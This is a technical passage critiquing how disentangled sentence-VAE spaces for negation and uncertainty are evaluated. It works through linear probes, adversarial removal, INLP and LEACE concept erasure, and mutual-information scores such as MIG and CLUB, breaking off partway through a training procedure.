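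The average F1 of 0.961 is also higher than the score for negated sentences. F1 is about 0.94 for those and 0.98 for the rest. Given the share of negated sentences, the published average precision and recall (0.951 and 0.972) are possible only if the probe finds about 97% of negated sentences and wrongly flags about 2.5% of the others. Since there are four times as many of the others, this produces about 128 false alarms against 1,300 correct detections.

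The scores are lower on Yelp, which the study attributes to differences between SFU's product reviews and Yelp's reviews of restaurants and shops. Some of the drop for negation, however, occurs because only 12.9% of the SFU+Yelp test sentences are negated. Opitz shows that macro F1 depends on how common each class is, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the probe made errors at the same rates as on SFU+Amazon, its macro F1 would still fall from 0.961 to about 0.946, roughly half of the drop to the observed 0.934.

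### Training and testing on the same labels

The test is partly circular. Training arranged the latent values so that a linear classifier could read the label from them, and the probe is also a linear classifier that uses the same kind of labels. The probe could do as well as the training classifier by copying its w and b. A high score therefore mainly shows that the training worked.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure a network without affecting it. Alain and Bengio probed the middle layers of image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer. This was informative because training did not directly require it, whereas the cross-entropy loss pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. The supervised negation and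 uncertainty spaces are like that last layer because they were trained with labels for the factors being probed, which makes their probe scores circular. The plain VAE's spaces were trained without labels, so its scores don't have this problem.

Testing on new sentences is still useful because a large network can memorise the labels of its training sentences, and a score on those wouldn't show whether it had learned anything general. To score 0.961 on sentences it has never seen, the encoder must have learned a rule that carries over. High accuracy on new sentences isn't guaranteed. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018), which describes one of the text models the 2022 study drew on, reports that a classifier predicting sentiment from the VAE version's sentiment space had an accuracy of 0.974 on Yelp but only 0.810 on Amazon.

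The paper doesn't state which sentences the researchers used to fit the probe. This hardly matters in a one-dimensional space, because a probe with two adjustable numbers can't memorise thousands of labels, but it would matter much more in a large space. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that linear classifiers trained on network layers with six datasets could fit their training labels without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Researchers can learn very little from a perfect training score in such a space, so they use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much of a score the probe itself can produce.

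Testing on new sentences leaves the circularity in the labels, because an encoder that has learned only the labelling classifiers' cue words will still pass. A more independent test would use the same latent values to predict the judgements of people who had no part in the original annotation.

### Why one dimension is enough, and what a flexible probe would change

One dimension is enough to encode a yes-or-no label, which needs only two distinguishable values. If the negation values in each class were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the error rates above would imply that the two class means are about 3.8 standard deviations apart. The style-transfer model used eight dimensions for sentiment, although its sentiment label also had only two values.

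Other factors need more than one dimension. Eastwood and Williams give the example of rotation. An angle of 359 degrees is almost the same as an angle of 1 degree, but on a line the two would be at opposite ends. In their experiments, several latent variables looked like sine or cosine curves of the angle, so a probe had to combine them non-linearly to recover it. This was one of their reasons for using random forests alongside linear regression. *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, a 2021 evaluation on synthetic sentences, also uses a random forest. It trains the forest on 80% of the latent codes and takes its accuracy on the remaining 20% as the informativeness score.

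A non-linear probe can cut a single dimension at several points, but logistic regression can cut it at only one. If a space put negated sentences at both ends and all the others in the middle, logistic regression would do poorly, but a decision tree with two cuts would get every sentence right. A more flexible probe should make little difference for the supervised spaces, because training has already arranged their values around one cut. It could matter for the plain VAE, but the study's estimate of mutual information, which doesn't assume a linear relation, suggests that there is little information for it to find. The plain VAE's negation space has 0.018 nats of information about negation, out of the 0.51 needed to know the label with certainty.

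Instead of choosing one probe, researchers can compare probes of increasing flexibility. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, plot the prediction loss against the probe's capacity, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, and define a score called explicitness:

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(L_base − L_best)].

Here A is the area between the curve and the lowest loss the representation allows, κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest capacities tried, L_base is the loss of a simple baseline, and L_best is the best possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from L_base to L_best as capacity grows.

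Larger representations tend to score better on this measure. For autoencoders trained on one image dataset, increasing the number of dimensions from 10 to 500 raised informativeness only from 0.99 to 1.0, but raised explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93. The added dimensions made the same information easier for a simple probe to use. The negation and uncertainty spaces have only one dimension each, so their high linear scores are a little more impressive than the same scores from a large space would be.

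### A space can be informative without being separate

Suppose that n is 1 for negated sentences and 0 for others, that u does the same for uncertainty, and that an encoder sets the negation value to

z = n + 0.3u.

The four possible values are 0, 0.3, 1 and 1.3. A cut at 0.65 predicts negation perfectly, so the space gets the highest possible informativeness score. But each value is also enough to determine whether the sentence is uncertain. A logistic regression trained to predict uncertainty would miss much of this information because certain and uncertain sentences alternate along the line. A probe with three cuts would recover all of it.

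Eastwood and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each dimension is a linear mixture equally informative about every factor. A linear probe on all the dimensions together recovers every factor perfectly, but the representation gets a disentanglement score of 0, the lowest possible. Recent work, including the survey by Zhang and colleagues and *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), still lists recoverability and disentanglement as separate properties.

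A high score also doesn't show that the decoder uses the space. *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi Supervised Variational Auto Encoders* (2021) explains how a model can learn to predict a label in one latent variable while its decoder ignores that variable and reconstructs the input entirely from the others. If this happened in the 2022 model, the negation value would predict the label almost perfectly but have no influence on whether the output contains "not".

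How much this matters depends on how the representation is used. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2019), in *Gated Variational Autoencoders*, note a debate over whether disentanglement helps with later tasks at all, or whether performance depends mostly on how informative the representation is. They consider disentanglement essential when someone needs to extract or mask one part of a representation. A sentiment classifier that uses all 64 dimensions could work well with the mixed negation value above. But someone replacing that value to remove a negation without changing the sentence's uncertainty would also need to know whether the original sentence was uncertain.

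## Testing whether other factors leak into a space

A negation space that also encodes uncertainty can pass an informativeness test, so researchers also need to probe each space for the factors it isn't meant to encode. Vasilakes and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic regression to all six combinations of space and label. The table gives the macro F1 for each combination on the SFU+Amazon test set.

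| Space → label | Plain VAE | INF | INF + ADV | INF + MIN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation → negation (target) | 0.530 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Negation → uncertainty | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.527 | 0.537 |
| Uncertainty → negation | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.548 |
| Uncertainty → uncertainty (target) | 0.562 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Content → negation | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.557 |
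| Content → uncertainty | 0.665 | 0.649 | 0.538 | 0.641 | 0.551 |

The target rows should be high. The other four rows measure leakage, so they should be at chance. In the plain VAE, the negation space predicts uncertainty about as well as it predicts negation, and the content space predicts both labels better than either small space does. The supervised objective (INF) raises the target rows above 0.95 but hardly changes the content rows. The encoder copies the label information into the small spaces but also leaves most of it in the content space.

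Vasilakes and colleagues hypothesised that if the factors are independent, supervision alone would make the spaces independent and invariant. The content-space scores are evidence against this, although supervision had a larger effect on SFU+Yelp than on SFU+Amazon, lowering the content space's F1 on SFU+Yelp from 0.671 to 0.591 for negation and from 0.624 to 0.579 for uncertainty. The study's wording obscures how little changed on SFU+Amazon. Vasilakes and colleagues describe the plain VAE's content space as uninformative about both labels and the supervised model's as slightly predictive of them, although the plain VAE has the higher scores.

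Leakage between the two small spaces is low under every objective, and some of it may be unavoidable because the labels are correlated. But a linear probe could miss some leakage between these spaces, as it would with the mixed value z = n + 0.3u.

### How close the content space is to random

When the model is trained with all three objectives, probes on the content space have an F1 of 0.557 for negation and 0.551 for uncertainty, which Vasilakes and colleagues describe as "near-random". The published precision, recall and F1 imply that the negation probe flags about 43% of the test sentences, though only 20.4% are negated. This suggests that the researchers weighted both classes equally when fitting it. Random guessing at that rate would give an F1 of about 0.47, so the probe is further above chance than it seems when compared with 0.5, the best score for guessing.

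The content space's macro recall, for which chance is always 0.5, is easier to judge:

| Training objective | Negation, SFU+Amazon | Uncertainty, SFU+Amazon | Negation, SFU+Yelp | Uncertainty, SFU+Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| INF | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.705 | 0.716 |
| INF + ADV | 0.619 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| INF + MIN | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
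| All three | 0.617 | 0.637 | 0.630 | 0.684 |

A macro recall of 0.617 means that the probe finds about 62% of negated sentences and wrongly flags about 39% of the others. A probe at chance would flag both groups at the same rate. With supervision alone, the two rates are about 77% and 26%, so the additional objectives remove a lot of the leakage. But the remaining scores of 0.617 and 0.637 are still about 15 standard errors above chance, since the standard error on 6,579 test sentences is less than 0.01.

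Overfitting could explain part of the excess, since this probe has 62 inputs. If the researchers fitted and scored it on the same test sentences, it could reach a macro recall of about 0.55 even on meaningless labels. That would still leave more than half of the excess unexplained.

The Yelp results are further from random. The content space's F1 for uncertainty is 0.559, almost the same as on SFU+Amazon, but its macro recall is 0.684. The probe finds about two thirds of the uncertain sentences and wrongly flags 30% of the others. F1 is still low because only 10.4% of the test sentences are uncertain, so false alarms outnumber correct detections by about four to one.

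"Weakly predictive" describes these content spaces better than "near-random". The scores don't show what the probe is using. It could be using traces of the cues themselves, subject matter that happens to go with complaints, or sentence length, which the content space encodes almost completely.

### How the adversarial objective works

The adversarial objective (ADV) tries to remove non-target information during training. It has three steps, which training repeats on every batch of sentences:

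1. Linear classifiers, the adversaries, try to predict the non-target factors from each space. The negation and uncertainty spaces have one adversary each. The content space has two, since both labels are non-target factors there.
2. Each adversary reduces its own cross-entropy loss. These errors do not reach the encoder, so the encoder does not learn to help the adversaries.
3. The encoder changes its latent values to maximise the entropy of the adversaries' predictions, which means making them as undecided as possible.

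For a predicted probability ŷ, the entropy is

H(ŷ) = −ŷ ln ŷ − (1 − ŷ) ln(1 − ŷ).

It is 0.33 nats at ŷ = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at ŷ = 0.5. The slope shows what the encoder does. If a = w·z + b is the adversary's score before it becomes a probability, then

dH/da = −a ŷ(1 − ŷ).

Raising the entropy therefore pushes *a* towards zero from either side, which moves the sentence towards the adversary's decision boundary. The full loss is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, summed over all four adversaries.

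Maximising the entropy of the adversaries' predictions avoids making them reliably wrong, which could happen if the encoder were trained to maximise their errors. A classifier that always answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly is as informative as one that is always right.

The entropy target is a prediction of 50%, but an adversary with no information about negation would predict 22.7%, the share of negated training sentences. This mismatch does little harm because an uninformed linear adversary has zero weights and so passes no gradient to the encoder. For the same reason, the objective cannot remove information that a linear classifier cannot use. If negated and non-negated sentences have the same average content vector but different spreads, the best linear adversary under cross-entropy has zero weights, so the encoder gets no gradient to remove the difference.

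On SFU+Amazon, the adversarial objective accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the content space. Adding it to supervision, without the MI-minimising objective (MIN), lowers the content space's F1 to 0.550 for negation and 0.538 for uncertainty, both slightly better than with all three objectives. With supervision and MIN alone, the scores are 0.638 and 0.641. On Yelp, the adversarial objective reduced uncertainty leakage much less, lowering macro recall from 0.716 to 0.702, while MIN lowered it to 0.689.

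The adversarial objective did not help without supervision, plausibly because the decoder needs information about whether to output "not". If the negation space doesn't provide that information, removing it from the content space makes reconstruction worse.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

An adversary's accuracy during training measures only what that classifier can detect at that moment, so it could stay near chance throughout training while the content space still encodes negation. Suppose two content dimensions could each encode negation. If the adversary relies on the first, the encoder can remove negation from that dimension and encode it in the second. Once the adversary has adjusted, the encoder can switch back. When training stops, a new classifier could still find negation in whichever dimension the encoder used last.

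In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a tweet's encoding reveals its author's race, gender or age. They trained an LSTM encoder to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer was trained to predict one of the demographic attributes from the encoding, and the encoder received the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed. The race labels were themselves predictions, based on location and wording. All labels were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

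After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets. After 50 epochs of training on sentiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, but the attacker reached 56.0%. The attacker was also more accurate in the other settings, where the adversary's accuracy was again close to 50%.

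| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage in every setting but did not eliminate it, even on the tweets used to train the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracies ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the remaining leakage was not just a failure to generalise to new tweets.

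Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment setting from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. Wider adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units, helped with gender and age but not with race in the sentiment setting. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust an adversary's training score without checking it against a separately trained attacker.

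Vasilakes and colleagues meet this condition, because their probe scores come from logistic regressions rather than from the adversaries. But both their probes and their adversaries are linear. The probes find noticeable leakage in the content space even though its training was designed to defeat linear classifiers, and a more flexible probe might find more.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, disputes the earlier attacker results. The study repeated the gender and age experiments with a test set from writers who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers still reached 53.7% accuracy for gender and 53.5% for age. But on other Twitter samples, hotel reviews, blogs and social media posts, most accuracies were close to 50%, with 55.1% for age on blogs the main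 exception. Attackers trained on encoders that had been trained without an adversary also failed on most of the new data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample.

They did not repeat the race experiment, in which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had scored 59.7% on 166,000 unseen tweets from the same corpus as its training data. Leakage in the 2022 model might also be specific to one source. If Amazon complaints about batteries often contain "not", a probe can use battery-related content to predict negation there, but that wouldn't help it with restaurant reviews. Only leakage that persists across sources suggests that the content space encodes negation itself.

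### Removing a factor with linear algebra

Another approach is to leave the encoder alone and edit its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with a weight vector w to predict the unwanted factor, then removes the part of every representation that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

After INLP removes the direction a linear classifier uses, that classifier can do no better than a constant guess. A new classifier may find another useful direction, so INLP repeats the procedure until linear classifiers fail. Ravfogel and colleagues call the result linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can beat guessing the majority class.

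"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to word vectors that differed in gender association. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction it used. Afterward, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, scored at chance, so testing with it alone would have wrongly suggested that the gender information was gone.

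INLP usually removes more directions than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that representations are linearly guarded, as measured by training loss instead of accuracy, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every example with its class mean cannot increase the loss. If the class means are all equal, this replacement gives every example the same output, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant.

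For a yes-or-no label, equalising the means requires removing only one direction. The LEACE method does so with the smallest possible average change. If δ is the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, it maps x to

x − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of the language model BERT. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing the most common class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class means guards against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the other relationships between words less. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that the number of INLP rounds depends on the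 choice of coordinates, so it is a poor measure of how many dimensions a factor occupies.

In the 2022 model, LEACE could remove linear information about both labels from the 62-dimensional content space by removing two dimensions. This does not work for the negation space, which has only one dimension. If the negation values have any linear relation to the uncertainty label, LEACE maps every sentence to the mean, μ, which erases negation along with uncertainty.

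### What linear guarding leaves behind

The guarantee in *LEACE* covers only the average loss of linear predictors, so a threshold on a single dimension can still detect negation after erasure. Suppose every negated sentence has the value 0 on some dimension, while a quarter of the others have −3 and the rest have 1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so logistic regression gives the dimension a weight of zero. Yet labelling everything below 0.5 as negated correctly classifies all the negated sentences and three quarters of the others, for a macro recall of 0.875. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that equal means do not force AUROC to 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

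Guarding can also hold for a whole dataset but fail within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from which nobody can predict gender overall but can still predict it among nurses. A content space could likewise be guarded against negation across all reviews but not within phone reviews.

Non-linear layers can make erased information linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE to the output of one block of a trained network, then fitted a new linear probe for the erased quantity. The probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the attention step of the next block, R² was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The decoder in the 2022 model is also non-linear, so it might recover negation from the content space even if a linear probe cannot.

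*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports similar results on chest X-rays, where non-linear probes found demographic information that linear probes had missed. In an exploratory comparison with one training run per setting, demographic probes scored 0.961 on an ordinary model and between 0.521 and 0.771 on models trained against several adversaries at once, with chance at 0.5.

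Some newer methods are designed to defeat non-linear probes too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the class distributions and reduces some probes to near-random accuracy, though erasure gets stronger only as the method keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a design close to the 2022 model. An encoder compresses a representation, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed code and the label of the unwanted factor. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty on statistical dependence discourages the encoder from including it.

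If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the method provably removes all information about the factor and keeps everything else, assuming the factor is independent of the remaining content. On biographies encoded with BERT, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed at about 74%. The best earlier method kept 61% profession accuracy at the same level of gender leakage. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so typical results may be somewhat worse.

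Simai and colleagues also show how far a strong probe can underestimate leakage. They applied an existing editing method, MiMiC, to a language model's internal states, then trained new probes to detect toxicity in them. The probes' accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 86.8% before editing. But MiMiC's edit is invertible, so it had removed no information and had only made the information harder to find. When the researchers reversed the edit and trained the probes again, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

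*LEACE* suggests that a representation could in principle hide a factor the way encryption hides a message, so that no practical probe would find it. A low probe score therefore shows only that the probes tried so far could not recover the factor well.

### A sound leakage test

The following procedure would test the 2022 content space more thoroughly than one logistic regression does. The same steps apply to the small spaces.

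1. **Freeze the encoder and train new probes.** The adversaries' own scores don't count. The probes should see the encoder's means as well as sampled values, because sampling noise hides information that a later user of the means would have.

2. **Use probes of several capacities.** The set should include decision trees and neural networks as well as logistic regression. Simai and colleagues use a network with five hidden layers, train it three times from different starting points, and count the highest accuracy. They warn that the common choice, a network with one layer of 100 units, underestimates leakage.

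3. **Keep the data separate.** One set of sentences should serve for fitting the probes, another for choosing the strongest, and a third for the final score. Choosing and scoring on the same sentences would favour whichever probe got lucky. All sentences from one review should go into the same set, and a further test on reviews from another site would show whether the leakage carries over, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

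4. **Measure chance with the same procedure.** Shuffling the labels and repeating every step, including the choice of the strongest probe, shows what score the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. For the small spaces, a second baseline should predict uncertainty from the negation label alone, and the reverse. If the negation space does no better than the negation label, correlation between the labels can explain the leakage.

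5. **Report intervals.** For the content space's macro recall of 0.617 on negation, a 95% interval based on the number of test sentences runs from about 0.60 to 0.63. It would be wider if it included the variation between encoders trained from different random starts, which requires repeating the whole training several times. With a test set of this size, even a perfect result could rule out only a macro recall above roughly 0.515, and only for the probes in the test.

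## Mutual information and correlation between spaces

Mutual information (MI) covers every relation between a space and a label, linear or not, because its definition involves no probe. Vasilakes and colleagues report both MI and probe scores. For the content space, the probes score close to chance, but the MI estimates suggest that the space still holds nearly a third of the information about both labels.

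### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label measures how uncertain someone is about it when they know only how common each value is:

H(v) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v).

In the SFU+Amazon test set, 20.4% of sentences are negated, so the entropy of the negation label is −0.204 ln 0.204 − 0.796 ln 0.796 = 0.506 nats. Uncertain sentences make up 15.2%, so the entropy of the uncertainty label is 0.426 nats, compared with 0.693 nats for an evenly split label.

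Mutual information is the part of this entropy that disappears once the latent value z is known. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) gives the two standard forms:

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z) = E[ln p(z, v) / (p(z) p(v))].

H(v|z) is the average entropy of v that remains after seeing z. MI is zero only if z and v are independent, and for a yes-or-no label it cannot exceed H(v). Suppose half of the test sentences are about batteries, and 30.8% of those are negated, compared with 10% of the rest. The average entropy within the two groups is 0.471 nats. Knowing the topic provides 0.035 nats of information about negation, or 7% of H(v).

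### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) as a score that needs no classifier. For one factor v it is

MIG = [I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)] / H(v),

where z₁ is the latent variable with the most information about the factor and z₂ is the runner-up. Dividing by the entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues considered using the highest MI alone, but that would give full marks to a model that stores the same factor in several places. It would also be too kind to a model whose latent variables each mix several factors, since each could still have a fair amount of information about any one of them. They developed MIG for single latent dimensions but note that it also applies to vectors, provided someone can estimate the MI. Vasilakes and colleagues apply it to their three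 spaces and report it separately for negation and uncertainty.

For the model trained with all three objectives, the negation space has 0.444 nats of information about negation and the content space has 0.147, so the MIG is (0.444 − 0.147) / 0.506 = 0.59. The table gives the published MI values for negation on SFU+Amazon, with the MIG for both factors calculated the same way.

| Training objective | Negation space, MI | Uncertainty space, MI | Content space, MI | MIG, negation | MIG, uncertainty |
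|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.297 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| INF | 0.434 | 0.013 | 0.222 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| INF + ADV | 0.431 | 0.008 | 0.166 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| INF + MIN | 0.443 | 0.008 | 0.182 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

For the four supervised models, these figures agree with the medians Vasilakes and colleagues report, which are about 0.4 with supervision alone, up to 0.55 with one further objective and up to 0.6 with both. The target spaces hardly change between these models, so almost all of the improvement comes from the content space losing information.

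On SFU+Yelp, the same calculation gives the full model a MIG of 0.38 for negation and 0.26 for uncertainty. Vasilakes and colleagues summarise the Yelp scores as about 0.4, which is close to the negation score but well above the uncertainty score. They attribute the drop to lower MI in the two small spaces and higher MI in the content space. But negated and uncertain sentences are rarer in the Yelp test set, so both labels have lower entropy (0.385 and 0.334 nats), which limits the MI any space can have with them. As a share of the uncertainty label's entropy, the uncertainty space's MI with that label falls only from 92% to 85%, while the content space's rises from 32% to 59%. Leakage into the content space therefore accounts for about four fifths of the drop in the uncertainty MIG.

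Estimating MI involves choices that make MIG scores from different papers hard to compare. Chen and colleagues call MIG unbiased because it has no classifier settings to choose, but they computed it from sampled latent values, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used the encoder's means and sorted each dimension into 20 bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used 50 bins for one dataset and 20 for another. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) adds that dividing by the entropy can be numerically unstable for continuous factors, although yes-or-no labels avoid that problem.

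### Information that the linear probe does not find

The estimated mutual information (MI) between the full model's content space and the negation label is 0.147 nats, or 29% of the label's entropy. The linear probe's yes-or-no answers have only about 0.017 nats of MI with the label. The probe computes these answers from the latent values, and processing those values cannot add information about the label. The true MI for the content space should therefore be at least 0.017 nats, apart from sampling error, but it is less clear whether it is close to 0.147.

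The content space may encode negation in a way that neither the linear probe nor the linear adversaries could detect. The published numbers fit this explanation. The content space's estimated MI is 0.075 nats lower in the full model than in the model with supervision alone. The information in the linear probe's answers falls by almost the same amount, from about 0.090 to 0.017 nats. In both models, the probe's answers leave roughly 0.13 nats unaccounted for, which would fit if the extra objectives removed only the information a linear classifier could detect.

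A constant upward error in the MI estimates would produce the same pattern. Vasilakes and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method published by Brian Ross in 2014. For each sentence, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest sentence with the same label, then counts how many sentences of either label lie within that distance. If the space contains no information about negation, a negated sentence has to look through about 15 neighbours to find three negated ones, because one sentence in five is negated. If the space separates the labels perfectly, the nearest three will do. The estimate is

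I ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(N_v)⟩ − ⟨ψ(m)⟩,

where N is the number of sentences, N_v the number with the same label, m the count of neighbours, ψ a function close to the logarithm, and ⟨ ⟩ an average over sentences.

Nearest-neighbour estimation of mutual information (MI) seems to work well in one dimension. For the supervised negation space, it gives 0.434 nats, close to the MI of about 0.40 nats between the probe's answers and the label. However, *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the older methods that become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows.

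It is also unclear whether the researchers ever estimated MI for all 62 content dimensions together. The function they used, from the software library scikit-learn, treats each dimension separately and returns 62 numbers. Vasilakes and colleagues do not explain how they got a single value from these, and the meaning of 0.147 depends on it:

- If it is the highest of the 62 values, then one dimension alone has 29% of the information about negation, despite an adversary trained to prevent this. That would be strong evidence of non-linear leakage.
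- If it is the sum, the average dimension has only 0.0024 nats. A sum counts information twice when two dimensions share it, and it also adds up small errors. The scikit-learn function replaces negative estimates with zero, so a dimension with no information gets a slightly positive estimate on average. An error of 0.002 nats per dimension would add up to about 0.12.

Both methods would miss information that exists only in combinations of values. For example, if a sentence is negated exactly when two content values have the same sign, the pair determines whether it is negated, even though each value alone may carry no information about negation.

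Repeating the estimate on shuffled labels would show how much of the 0.147 is error, and a non-linear probe could raise the lower bound of 0.017. Without either check, the MI values are good evidence that the extra objectives reduced leakage, but they don't reliably show how much remains.

### A high gap in the wrong space

MIG measures how concentrated the information about a factor is in a single space, regardless of which space that is. In the plain VAE, the content space has 0.297 nats of information about negation and the next-highest space has 0.018, so the MIG is 0.55. This is close to the full model's 0.59, even though the plain VAE keeps its information about negation in the space meant for everything except negation and uncertainty. Supervision lowers the negation MIG from 0.55 to 0.42 because, although the negation space now has the most information about negation, the information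 still in the content space narrows the gap.

The paper gives a very different figure for the plain VAE, about 0.014 for both factors, which its authors considered too small to plot. The appendix defines MIG as in the formula above, with the maximum taken over all the latent spaces, and that definition does not give 0.014. Comparing only the two small spaces does, since (0.018 − 0.011) / 0.506 for negation and (0.022 − 0.016) / 0.426 for uncertainty both come to 0.014. But leaving out the content space would give the supervised model a negation score of 0.83, and the reported median is about 0.4. The baseline and supervised scores therefore don't seem to come from the same calculation. The published values are not enough to determine why, and with MI rounded to three decimals, the match could even be a coincidence.

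The discrepancy matters because the supervised scores look impressive by comparison with the baseline. A small change to the formula, subtracting the highest non-target space's MI from the *target* space's MI, would measure what the researchers wanted to know. It gives the plain VAE −0.55 for negation and −0.43 for uncertainty, and leaves the supervised scores unchanged.

MIG has another gap in coverage. If an encoder put both negation and uncertainty into the negation dimension and nowhere else, each factor would have one informative space and no runner-up, and both MIG scores could be perfect. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) introduced a companion score, MIG-sup, for this case. It starts from a latent variable and compares factors, whereas MIG starts from a factor and compares latent variables:

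MIG-sup = [I(z; v₁) / H(v₁)] − [I(z; v₂) / H(v₂)],

where v₁ is the factor that z has the largest share of information about and v₂ is the next. The published score is the average over all latent dimensions that carry meaning. For the full model, the negation space gets 0.444 / 0.506 − 0.007 / 0.426 = 0.86 and the uncertainty space gets 0.90. In the plain VAE, the two spaces get 0.00 and 0.03, so MIG-sup exposes the failure that MIG overlooks.

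MIG-sup is only a partial remedy. Swapping the negation and uncertainty spaces would leave both of their scores unchanged, because the formula doesn't specify which factor belongs in which space. The score is also of little use for the content space, which has no labelled factor. The full model's content space scores 0.03 because it has similar shares of information about both labels, but a content space with no information about either would score 0.

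### How the MI-minimising objective works

Vasilakes and colleagues use MIG to measure independence between spaces, but MIG and MIG-sup compare spaces only with labels. Neither score would detect information that the spaces share about an unlabelled property, such as sentence length. In the full model, a linear regression on the content space explains 90% of the variance in length, compared with 6% for the negation space and 4% for the uncertainty space, so the content space probably shares some information about length with the other two.

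The MI-minimising objective (MIN) works on the dependence between spaces directly. Since training tries to make MI small, it needs an upper bound. Pushing down a lower bound might only make the bound looser. Cheng, Hao and colleagues derived the one used here, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB). For the two small spaces it is

CLUB = E_pairs[ln p(zᵤ|zₙ)] − E_shuffled[ln p(zᵤ|zₙ)].

The first average is over real pairs, where both values come from the same sentence, and the second is over shuffled pairs, where the uncertainty and negation values come from different sentences. If the spaces are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the bound is zero. Otherwise, the negation value predicts the uncertainty value from its own sentence better than one from a random sentence.

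CLUB is never below the true MI. Both have the same first term, but MI subtracts the average of ln p(zᵤ). Since p(zᵤ) is the average of p(zᵤ|zₙ) over all negation values, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts the same amount or less. CLUB and MI are equal only when the spaces are independent.

The bound can be loose. If both values are normally distributed with correlation r, the true MI is −½ ln(1 − r²), while CLUB is r² / (1 − r²). These are 0.020 and 0.042 nats at r = 0.2, 0.34 and 0.96 at r = 0.7, and 1.96 and 49 at r = 0.99.

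Nobody knows the true p(zᵤ|zₙ), so a small neural network has to approximate it. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder draws latent values for a batch of sentences.
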